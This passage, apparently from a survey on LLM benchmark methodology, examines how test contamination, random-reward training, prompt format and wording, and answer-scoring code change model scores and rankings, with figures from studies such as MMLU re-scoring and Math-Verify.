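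With this method, the tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, except the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, lost nearly all of their 27-point lead over the base model. Similarly, a Llama 3.2 3B model with extra mathematical pretraining rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500, and its tuned version's lead shrank from 49 points to 6.

One labelled question can't teach a model that much mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the base models already had, which could be problem-solving ability or remembered solutions.

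### Two explanations for Qwen2.5-Math's gains

Experiments with useless rewards raise the same question. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems but decided each reward by a simulated coin toss. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 70.8%, compared with 78.5% when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding only wrong answers raised the score by 24.1 points. The same useless rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse.

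Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to leaked questions. In their completion test, the model restored more than half of MATH-500 from partial questions, and they argue that the training makes it retrieve the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis.

The other explanation is that the base model could already solve the problems but was unfamiliar with the format. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran the unchanged Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with four prompts:

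| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's conversation layout | 0.0% |
| Qwen's chat template | 50.6% |
| Four worked examples | 61.6% |
| The question alone | 69.0% |

Removing the template gave nearly the same score as training with coin-toss rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a base model given worked examples in its prompt. Against that baseline, the gain from coin-toss rewards shrinks from 21 points to about 9. Wu and colleagues also accept that much of the apparent gain comes from adapting to the template.

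But the effect of the prompt doesn't rule out leaks. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained it on plain questions followed by answers, which would make a bare question the most familiar format for any problem. Leaked questions may have appeared in the same plain form. In the completion test, the chat template sharply reduced the share of truncated questions that the model answered. Removing the template could therefore help the model both solve new problems and recall leaked ones.

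Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. It got 60.9% of the questions right when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the score to only 60.9%, about half of the gain from random rewards, so something else must have improved too.

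A detail of the training algorithm may explain how random rewards can change the model. The algorithm discourages a token's probability from moving more than 20% from its previous value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, it discourages moves above 0.6 or below 0.4. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the algorithm discourages only falls of more than 20%. Answers that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely. Wu and colleagues think these are memorised answers, while the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* describes them more generally as behaviours learned in pretraining.

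Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the mechanism and the role of leaks. They calculate that this bias is too weak to provide a useful learning signal, and report that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models. Alibaba makes both QwQ and Qwen, so the Llama result is the stronger evidence that leaks can't be the whole explanation. The Llama result also conflicts with the failures that Shao and colleagues found in other Llama models, so the choice of model and training settings probably matters.

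### What fresh problems could show

Wang and Heckel's result can't settle the dispute because both explanations predict it. Practising on MATH-500 would close the gap by teaching the format to a base model that was unfamiliar with it, but if the model had memorised the questions, practice could also close the gap by helping it retrieve the answers. The tuned versions come from the same base model, so they share whatever it memorised.

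Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on 250 of the MATH-500 questions and testing on the other 250. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves, so the models hadn't just learned the questions they were trained on. But both halves were public before Qwen 2.5 came out, so a model that had memorised the test in pretraining would do well on both.

A better experiment would repeat the comparison on new problems that match MATH-500 in topic, difficulty and answer format. The evaluator would train the model on one set of new problems and test it on another. Suppose training raises the base model's score on MATH-500 from 50% to 75%. If its score on the new problems also rises, from 40% to 65%, unfamiliarity with the format is enough to explain the gain. If that score only reaches 43%, most of the gain on MATH-500 probably came from recall. A result in between would mean both contributed.

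Wu and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment. They generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on another 300. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model learning the format. These gains faded on the 10-step problems. Performance collapsed when they rewarded wrong answers.

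This is good evidence that random rewards don't improve arithmetic in general, but the problems are very different from those in MATH-500. They require long decimal calculations but no choice of method. Exact answers are so rare that Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for close ones. Random rewards might still bring out the ability to solve new algebra or geometry problems, which this experiment didn't test.

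Shao and colleagues' results on a real contest, the AIME, are suggestive but not decisive, because the contest is so short that 10 points are only about three problems. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which was written after the training cutoffs of all the models they tested, rewards other than the correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Giving model families the same training before a test doesn't correct for leaked questions. If a newer family has memorised MATH-500 and an older one hasn't, the training may even widen the gap between their scores by making it easier for the newer family to recall what it memorised. The evaluator also needs questions that neither family has seen.

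### Potential and readiness

One objection to train-before-test is that most people use models as released. If a model can't answer in the requested format, its users get worse answers, even if fine-tuning would have fixed the problem.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept that ordinary testing is the right way to judge whether a model is ready to use. Their method measures what they call potential, or how well a model does after adaptation. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang compares ordinary testing to an exam on material that only some students happened to cover in earlier courses. The marks show which students are prepared now, but are a poorer guide to who would do best if they all took the same course.

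The distinction is sound, and a model can win one comparison and lose the other. A company that is replacing a 2023 model with a current one, and does not plan to train it further, should compare the two as released. Giving both models the same training first is the better way to judge whether pretraining has improved.

A model's potential also depends on how much training the evaluator gives it. The ranking study used small adapters and at most 50,000 examples, and acknowledges that this may not have adapted every model fully. A model that learns slowly could rank higher with ten times as much data.

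### Cost and missing training data

Equal training costs far more than ordinary testing. Wang and Heckel measured the time for a very small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, on GSM8K:

| Method | Time | Relative to ordinary testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | 19 minutes | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning, then testing | 2 hours 6 minutes | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then testing | 10 hours 19 minutes | about 32 |

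The fine-tuning figure depends on the large mathematics datasets that Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt used, and would be lower with fewer examples. They argue that evaluators could also save money by running fewer benchmarks, since the rankings agree more closely after training. That works for separating small models from large ones, but less well for models of the same size, whose rankings still differ considerably between benchmarks.

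Cost also limited the ranking study to models with at most 14 billion parameters, all released before 2025. The study therefore can't show whether equal training would make rankings agree for today's much larger open-weight models, or for models that reason at length before answering.

Many newer benchmarks have no training questions. AIME, for example, has no official training set, so an evaluator has to find similar questions elsewhere. Wang and Heckel's method avoids this problem when answers are short enough to compare. It doesn't suit programming tasks, where two correct programs can look very different and the most common answer is a poor guide to the right one.

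## How prompt and answer format change rankings

Because equal training is often impractical, most evaluators run the models as released and give them all the same prompt. The ranking then depends partly on a prompt layout chosen for convenience, so the comparison is less fair than it looks.

### Why a harmless change can move a score

Every character in a prompt can affect which continuation is most likely. Training data often puts "Question:" on one line and "Answer:" on the next. If an evaluator puts both on one line, separated by two vertical bars, a person reads the same question, but the model has probably seen few texts laid out that way.

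Even a space in the prompt can matter. Gu and colleagues point out that most tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. If each option letter starts a line but the answer comes after a space, the model has to produce a token that didn't appear in the list of options. Their OLMES standard avoids this by putting a space before each option letter.

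Models can also favor certain answer letters or positions regardless of the question. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 million model outputs to prompts that differ only in form. On HellaSwag, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. One of the option orders tested always puts the right answer first. A model that nearly always picks the first option would score close to 100% with that order and very badly with some others, so position bias probably explains much of the range. The effect is much smaller on ordinary benchmarks, which don't order their options this way.

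The worked examples can also introduce bias. If four of the five examples have the answer A, a model may lean towards A, and it may also repeat the answer of the last example. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes a correction for such biases. The evaluator replaces the question with "N/A", records which answers the model still assigns higher probabilities, and adjusts the model's probabilities to cancel that bias. OLMES instead uses five hand-picked examples per test, with the right answers spread evenly over the letters.

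The chat template affects base and tuned models in opposite ways. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer between markers that show where the user's message ends and its own begins. Without them, it may continue the question instead of answering it. These markers are unfamiliar input for many base models. In the MATH-500 experiment in the previous section, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse with Qwen's chat template than with the question alone. An evaluator can therefore handicap base models by applying templates to every model, or tuned models by applying them to none.

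### Measuring the spread

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, made the first large measurement of these effects. They wrote a small grammar that builds a prompt format out of parts. Each field has a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text, and another string joins one field to the next. For questions with options, the grammar also varies the labels (letters, numbers or Roman numerals) and the brackets around them. It can produce both of these formats:

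```
Passage: <text>
Answer: <text>

PASSAGE: <text> || ANSWER: <text>
```

The field names change only in capitalization, so all versions of a prompt have the same meaning. Extra rules exclude combinations that nobody would write.

Sclar and colleagues drew ten formats at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They ran Llama 2 and Falcon models on up to 1,000 questions per task, with one or five worked examples that stayed the same in every format. Then they calculated the spread:

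> spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

The median spread in scores across prompt formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B on one task. Using a larger model, more examples or an instruction-tuned model didn't eliminate the spread. On a task that involves sorting passages by type of stereotype, Llama 2 7B scored 4.3% with colons after "passage" and "answer" and 82.6% without them.

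The 76-point figure is the worst case among many tasks and settings, so the median is a better guide to what an evaluator should expect. The spread also grows with the number of formats tested, because each new format may score higher or lower than all the previous ones. When Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats with Llama 2 70B and one worked example, the median spread was 17.1 points and the maximum was 87.6. Spreads are therefore not comparable between studies that tested different numbers of formats.

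Evaluators also can't easily predict which formats will do well. Changing a single element, such as a separator, moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 11% of cases, but hardly any element had a consistent effect across tasks. Sclar and colleagues also followed chains of three formats, each differing from the last by one small change. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain about a third of the time, as it would if the three scores were in random order. An evaluator therefore can't expect to find a good format by improving a poor one step by step.

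### Why a shared format can still be unfair

Even a large spread would leave a ranking unchanged if a bad format lowered every model's score by the same 10 points. Sclar and colleagues therefore also compared formats in pairs and measured how often the format that was better for one model was also better for another.

| Models compared | Same format better for both |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | 57.5% |
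| Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B | 55.9% |
| Falcon 7B and its instruction-tuned version | 61.1% |

Chance would give 50%. Ignoring ties, these shares correspond to a Kendall's tau of only 0.12 to 0.22, so format rankings are only weakly correlated, even between two sizes of the same model family.

An invented example shows what this does to a comparison between an old and a new family:

| Format | Older family | Newer family | Newer family's lead |
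|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options on separate lines | 58 | 66 | 8 |
| Letters in brackets, all on one line | 64 | 61 | −3 |
| Numbered options with semicolons | 55 | 59 | 4 |
| Average | 59 | 62 | 3 |

The newer family is 3 points better on average, but depending on the format, an evaluator could report an 8-point lead or rank the older family first. If the newer family had scored 61, 67 and 58 instead, its average would still be 62 and its spread would rise from 7 points to 9, but it would lead by exactly 3 points in every format. The ranking is unstable only when format affects the two families' scores differently.

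The same point can be put as a formula. If each family's score has a standard deviation σ across formats, and the correlation between the two is ρ, the standard deviation of the gap is:

> σ_gap = σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

Suppose two model families' scores have the same standard deviation, σ, across formats, and a correlation of ρ. If ρ = 1, the gap between the families is the same in every format, however large σ is. If σ is 5 points and ρ is 0.2, the standard deviation of the gap is 6.3 points. A family that is 6 points better on average would then score lower than the other in about one format in six, if the gaps follow a normal distribution.

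Such reversals also happen with real models. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other model led by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. In those cases, an evaluator who tested only one of the two formats would have found a significant lead and seen no sign of the reversal.

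### Rankings under different wordings

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of the instructions instead of the layout. They tested 20 models, 16 of them open-weight and instruction-tuned, on 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million instances in all. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5 wrote paraphrases and a person removed the bad ones, which left roughly 175 to 240 per task.

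Kendall's W measures how closely the rankings from all the prompt paraphrases agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, W was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder reasoning tasks, it was between 0.63 and 0.87. On one of these harder tasks, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 with one wording and ninth with another.

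For 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases gave rankings with a negative tau, meaning that more pairs of models changed order than kept it. But some pairs of paraphrases would disagree badly through sampling error alone, because 240 paraphrases form almost 29,000 pairs and each paraphrase was tested on only 100 questions. The overall effect of wording is a better test, and it was significant for 21 of the 25 tasks. Mizrahi and colleagues also found unstable rankings on 14 further tasks with instructions that people wrote after the models were trained, so leaked wordings can't be the whole explanation.

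In one comparison on simple language tasks, models built on LLaMA (2023) did about as well as models built on the older T5 when each had its best prompt wording. Averaged over all wordings, the LLaMA models fell behind because many paraphrases brought their accuracy close to zero. On a rhyming task, Vicuna 13B, which is based on LLaMA, scored 74% with its best wording and 15% on average. How the two families compare therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure performance with a good prompt or an ordinary one.

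In *DOVE*, Habba and colleagues combined six label styles, seven separators, six option orders, 13 wordings, and either no examples or five, which gives 6,552 prompts for each of 7,800 questions. They ran five small open-weight models from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families. When results were averaged over the other variations, the OLMo model did best with Greek letters labelling the options, while Mistral 7B did better with two other label styles. Changing only the wording moved Mistral's accuracy by 8 points. They report that the ranking of the models also changes, but don't give an overall measure of how much.

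Mistral also did unusually well with MMLU's original wording. In 35 of the 57 subjects, its score with that wording was more than one standard deviation above its average over all prompts. The original wording may just be a good prompt, but models trained after MMLU's release could also have had it in their training data.

More recent results suggest that rankings on some tests are fairly stable. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions, first with synonyms and then with a different sentence structure, and ran 23 models on both versions.

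| Test | Average loss with synonyms | Tau with synonyms | Average loss with new structure | Tau with new structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.7 | 0.98 | 1.6 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap, F1) | 3.4 | 0.93 | 2.7 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (medical cases, out of 50) | 1.3 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

Tau measures how closely the ranking on the rewritten test matches the ranking on the original. MMLU had the largest drop in scores but the most stable ranking, since nearly all the models that scored well above chance lost between 6 and 10 points. Scores on MMLU also ranged from 13% to 86%, so most models were too far apart to change places. On SQuAD, where many models scored within a few points of each other, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 14th to 9th when the sentence structure changed.

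Some of the synonyms changed the meaning as well as the style. In one psychology question, the right answer "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which isn't the name of Maslow's theory. This makes the question harder for students as well as models, so the 7.7-point drop overstates the effect of harmless rewording. The study also kept the prompt layout fixed, so its stable MMLU ranking doesn't contradict what Sclar and colleagues found for separators and labels.

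### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how evaluators score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and compared two scoring methods. The conventional method for multiple-choice tests uses the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. In the other method, the model writes an answer, and a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges whether it means the same as the correct one.

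On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, and the rankings were also more stable. The table gives the average Spearman rank correlation between templates (maximum 1) for the four open-weight models.

| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|
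| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A likely reason is that a tuned model often begins its answer with a phrase like "The correct answer is". The bare options then all have low probabilities, and the most probable one may be a poor guide to the answer the model would give. A template that asks for only the letter removes the problem, so the score rises sharply. On MATH, where the conventional code recognises different ways of writing the same expression, the rank correlation was already 0.96 and the judge made no difference. This supports the argument, because good code was enough to make the scores stable.

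However, using the judge doesn't make individual answers stable. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. The average score can stay the same if a template that leads to a wrong answer on one question leads to a right answer on another. Sadrieh found a similar pattern in four models from two families, where the interaction between the prompt and the question accounted for 54% of the variability in results on single questions. Such changes mostly cancel out over a long test, but they may not over a short one, and models with similar scores can then swap places. This may be why the GPQA correlation reached only 0.50.

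The reply applies best to instruction-tuned models from 2024 onwards. All four open-weight models in the study are instruction-tuned, date from 2024 or later, and have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Evaluators use option probabilities for small and old base models because these models often fail to write an answer that a judge could grade.

For base models, scoring written answers can increase format sensitivity. Most of the open-weight models that Sclar and colleagues tested were base models, and the median spread across prompt formats was 7.5 points when answers were scored by option probabilities. When the team instead checked whether the written output began with the right answer, the median spread was 12 to 28 points, depending on the model. For Falcon 7B, accuracy had a correlation above 0.9 with the share of outputs that matched any valid option, so a bad format mostly stopped the model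 from giving a valid answer. A judge would recognize correct answers in unexpected wording, but probably couldn't help with outputs that are off task.

The best format can also depend on the scoring method. In the stereotype task, removing the colons raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when answers were scored by option probabilities, but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% when the model wrote its answer. It is hard to attribute such a result entirely to the model or entirely to the scoring. *DOVE* also found large differences between prompts, even though it counted an output as correct if its meaning was closest to the right option. The next section covers errors in answer-extraction code, which are a separate problem.

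### Are newer families less sensitive?

There is only thin evidence that newer models cope better with unusual prompts. If they do, format mostly distorts the older family's score. *POSIX* (2024) provides the most direct comparison. Its index measures how much the probabilities of a model's responses shift when the prompt changes but its intent doesn't. When the prompt template varied on difficult reasoning tasks, the index was 0.73 for Llama 2 7B and 0.58 for Llama 3 8B, so the newer base model was less sensitive. The tuned Llama 2 7B was the most sensitive of the three, at 0.99. The ranges around these averages are wide (±0.30 to ±0.39). The index also can't be converted into points on a test, because a shift in probabilities doesn't always change the answer.

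Models from mid-2024 can still be very sensitive to prompt format. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between the worked examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and similar symbols. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B, all instruction-tuned. The researchers could rank any of the three first by choosing the character. On CommonsenseQA, the gap was larger for Llama 3.1 70B (40 points) than for the 8B version (29.1 points).

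These spreads are again the gaps between the best and worst characters. GPT-4o's spread was 45.6 points, but it averaged 69.3% over all 30 characters, and its 33.0% with the question mark accounts for more than half of the variance in its scores. Evaluators rarely separate examples with question marks, and Su and colleagues found that the ordinary line break works well. They also found that naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen 2.5's MMLU score by 14.2 points, which suggests that the model had difficulty identifying where one example ended and the next began.

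The synonym experiment by Kostić and colleagues covers newer models. The last column below shows each model's drop in MMLU score divided by its original margin over the 25% expected from guessing. This makes strong and weak models easier to compare, because a model that starts near 25% has few points to lose before it reaches the guessing level.

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Released | Original score | Loss with synonyms | Share of lead over guessing lost |
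|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21% |
| Ministral 8B | October 2024 | 61.7 | 7.6 | 21% |
| Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | 71.2 | 8.7 | 19% |
| Qwen 3 4B | July 2025 | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |
| Qwen 3 235B | July 2025 | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |

Robustness does not clearly improve with release date among either the smaller or the larger models. Kostić and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust on MMLU, because they lose more points. However, the larger models in the table lose a slightly smaller share of the points they could lose.

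None of these experiments tests both a family from 2023 and one from 2025 or 2026 on the same set of formats, so evaluators have no general correction to apply and have to measure the format sensitivity of the models they are comparing.

### Testing several formats

The simplest remedy is to draw several plausible formats at random, run every model on all of them, and report the average gap and its range. In the earlier example, the gap had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across formats, so averaging over ten formats would reduce the error from the choice of format to about 2 points. Every model should be tested on the same formats, or with the same number of attempts to find its best one, because a family with more attempts is more likely to get a lucky score.

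Running the full test in ten formats takes ten times as much computation as running it in one, but an evaluator can use fewer questions per format. To estimate the spread in scores rather than the average, Sclar and colleagues developed a search that uses most of its questions on the formats that look best or worst so far. With 320 formats and 51,200 model runs, it came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the questions equally among the formats missed it by up to 4 points.

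Mizrahi and colleagues recommend comparing models by their best score across prompts when a developer will build one fixed prompt into a product, and by their average score when the goal is to judge how well the models handle different wordings. The highest-scoring prompt needs checking on new questions, because some of its advantage will be luck.

OLMES addresses a larger difference, between lettered options and cloze format. It scores each model both ways and keeps the better result, so that an old base model that can't use answer letters doesn't score at chance level. The table compares its ARC-Challenge scores with those of the first Open LLM Leaderboard.

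| Model | Leaderboard (cloze) | OLMES | Format that OLMES kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 47.9 | 49.7 | cloze |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 54.2 | cloze |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 67.3 | letters |
| Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 78.6 | letters |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | 79.3 | letters |

The OLMES rule scores each model in its better format, but this can mean comparing scores from different tasks. Llama 3 8B's score comes from prompts that list the four options, which allows it to compare them, while Llama 2 7B's comes from prompts that leave them out. Llama 3 8B leads Llama 2 7B by 7.1 points on the leaderboard and by 25.1 under OLMES. Part of the 25.1-point lead probably reflects practice with answer letters, which accounted for most of the newer base models' lead on this test at equal compute. OLMES works well for comparing what base models can do as released, but to judge whether pretraining has improved,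 evaluators should report every model's score in both formats.

OLMES also fixes one layout and one set of examples for each format. Habba and colleagues warn that such a standard can disadvantage a model that does badly with those particular choices. Running both formats in several layouts would reduce that risk, and the extra computation is manageable for tests where the model only has to assign probabilities to a few short answers.

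## How scoring code changes the result

A scoring program finds the final answer in a model's output, normalises it (removes differences in layout that don't matter) and compares it with the reference answer. Any of these steps can cause the program to mark a correct answer wrong, even when the model followed the prompt.

### How a correct answer loses its mark

Suppose the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}`, which is how the typesetting language LaTeX writes ½, and a model ends its solution like this:

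```
So the probability is \boxed{0.5}.
```

If a model writes its final answer as `\boxed{0.5}` and the reference answer is `1/2`, the score depends on how the code extracts and compares the answers. Code that searches only for the words "The answer is" finds nothing and marks the solution wrong. Code that searches for `\boxed`, the LaTeX command that draws a box around a result, extracts `0.5` but still marks it wrong if it compares the two answers character by character. Removing spaces and dollar signs first doesn't help, because `0.5` stays the same. Code that compares the answers as mathematical expressions finds them equal and marks the solution correct.

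For multiple-choice questions, some scoring code takes the model's first token as its choice. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which such code records as option A.

Normalising can also stop a correct answer from matching the reference. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post about the reading test DROP, describes an output in which the model correctly answered "10", left a blank line and began another passage. The code split the text at spaces but not at line breaks, so it treated "10" and the next word as one item. It converted the reference answer to "10.0" but could not convert the model's item to a number, so the two did not match.

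The evaluator can cut an answer off before the model has finished. The DROP code stopped every output at the first full stop, which turned 12.25 into 12. On GSM8K, the first Open LLM Leaderboard stopped outputs at a colon, which penalised wordy models. A user's post, *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, shows an output that said to add three typing speeds and divide by 3, but was cut off at the next colon, before the correct average.

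The effect of such errors on a score depends on three quantities:

> measured score = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

Here *a* is the share of questions the model answers correctly, *r* is the share of its correct answers that the code accepts, and *w* is the share of its wrong answers that the code accepts. For rule-based code in mathematics, *w* is usually close to zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports average values of *r* between 0.86 and 0.93.

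If *r* is the same for two families, the code shrinks the gap between them but keeps their order. If *r* differs, the code can create a gap where none exists. Suppose both families answer 70% of the questions correctly, and the code accepts 95% of one family's correct answers and 75% of the other's. They score 66.5% and 52.5%, a 14-point gap despite equal ability. Such differences are realistic. In *ABCD* (2026), the main extraction rule for MMLU-Pro succeeded on over 95% of most models' outputs but on only 70% to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces. Fallback rules handled many of the remaining outputs.

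### The 2023 dispute over MMLU

In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Falcon 40B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, ranked above all of them. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that run MMLU. All three gave the model five worked examples and showed it the lettered options, but they scored different things:

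- The original code, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored every other token.
- HELM, Stanford's benchmark suite, had the model write its answer and gave a mark only for the right letter.
- The Harness, a library from the research group EleutherAI that the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full answers.

If a model's most probable next token was "Zygote", but the correct answer's letter was more probable than the other three letters, the original code marked the answer correct and HELM marked it wrong. The table shows the scores in percent.

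| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The models' ranking depended on the scoring code. Falcon 40B came first with the Harness and third with the other two implementations. Falcon 7B moved from fifth with the Harness to last with the original code. These results contradict one user's earlier argument in *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported* that the absolute numbers didn't matter, because every model got the same prompt and their relative quality would still show.

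The original code and HELM gave every model scores within 2.4 points of each other, so with five examples it made little difference whether the model wrote the letter or the code read its probability. The Harness lowered the strongest models' scores and raised the weakest ones'. LLaMA 65B led GPT-NeoX 20B, a model from 2022, by 37.4 points with the original code and by 15.5 with the Harness. A plausible reason is that the three weakest models could not use answer letters but could show some knowledge when the Harness scored full answers. The Harness prompt also differed slightly, leaving out the line naming the subject and adding the word "Choices".

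A second cause affected only the LLaMA family. According to users in *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, the Harness split the prompt and answer into tokens incorrectly, and fixing this raised LLaMA-based models' scores by about 5 points on average. Neither discussion gives scores with only one of the two problems fixed, so it isn't clear how much of LLaMA 65B's 15-point deficit came from each. Contributors then changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face re-ran the leaderboard.

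### Standardised scores, and what the standard leaves open

By 2024, published MMLU scores for open-weight models were much more comparable than they had been a year earlier. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Mai and Liang gave 25 models the same five examples per subject, had them write the letter of their chosen answer, and compared the results with the scores the developers had reported. The two scores were within 2 points of each other for 16 of the 17 open-weight models.

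| Model | Developer's score | HELM score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 45.8 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 66.8 | +0.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 61.0 | 62.6 | +1.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |
| Phi-2 | 56.7 | 58.4 | +1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |

Mistral 7B was the exception. It led Phi-2 by 3.4 points in the developers' figures but trailed it by 1.8 on HELM. All eight closed models scored lower on HELM than in their developers' figures, by up to 5.0 points. Claude 3 models answered in full sentences, so Mai and Liang added an instruction, for that family only, to reply with a single letter.

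Scoring every model the same way makes scores comparable, but the ranking can still depend on the method chosen. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested 12 instruction-tuned models on 3,679 questions from MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. When the models answered by writing a letter, Gemma 4 31B, from 2026, came first with 88.0%, and Mixtral 8x7B, from 2023, came 11th with 62.9%. With cloze scoring, Mixtral and Llama 3.3 70B took the top two places, and Gemma 4 31B fell to ninth or tenth.

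Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters more than option order or prompt format. However, switching to cloze scoring changes the prompt as well as the scoring code, and the records don't distinguish wrong answers from answers the code couldn't read, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of scoring code. It is still strong evidence against ranking current tuned models by cloze scores alone.

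### Re-scoring 3,751 models

In mathematics, Hugging Face could measure the effect on a whole leaderboard. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard used the 1,324 hardest problems from the MATH test set. Its code required each solution to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct.", a phrase from the evaluation of Minerva, Google's mathematics model from 2022. The five worked examples in the prompt showed the phrase, but many models ignored it. In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the code with its own library, Math-Verify, and re-scored every model ever submitted. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of what the old code had missed:

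| Step | The model's answer | Problem with the old code |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | `\boxed{5}` | Required phrase missing |
| Reading it | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | Could not read intervals |
| Reading it | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Kept only the 0 |
| Comparing it | 0.333333 for 1/3 | Did not allow for rounding |
| Comparing it | k = 1 for 1 | Did not recognise "k =" |

Under Math-Verify, the models got credit for 61 more problems on average, or 4.66 points. Algebra scores rose most, by 8.27 points, probably because algebra answers are often sets or matrices. The gains differed so much between families that adding or subtracting 4.66 points for every model would not have corrected the comparison. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in boxes that the old code couldn't read. If Math-Verify accepted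 few wrong answers, the old code had recognised less than half of the Qwen models' correct answers and little more than a third of the DeepSeek models'.

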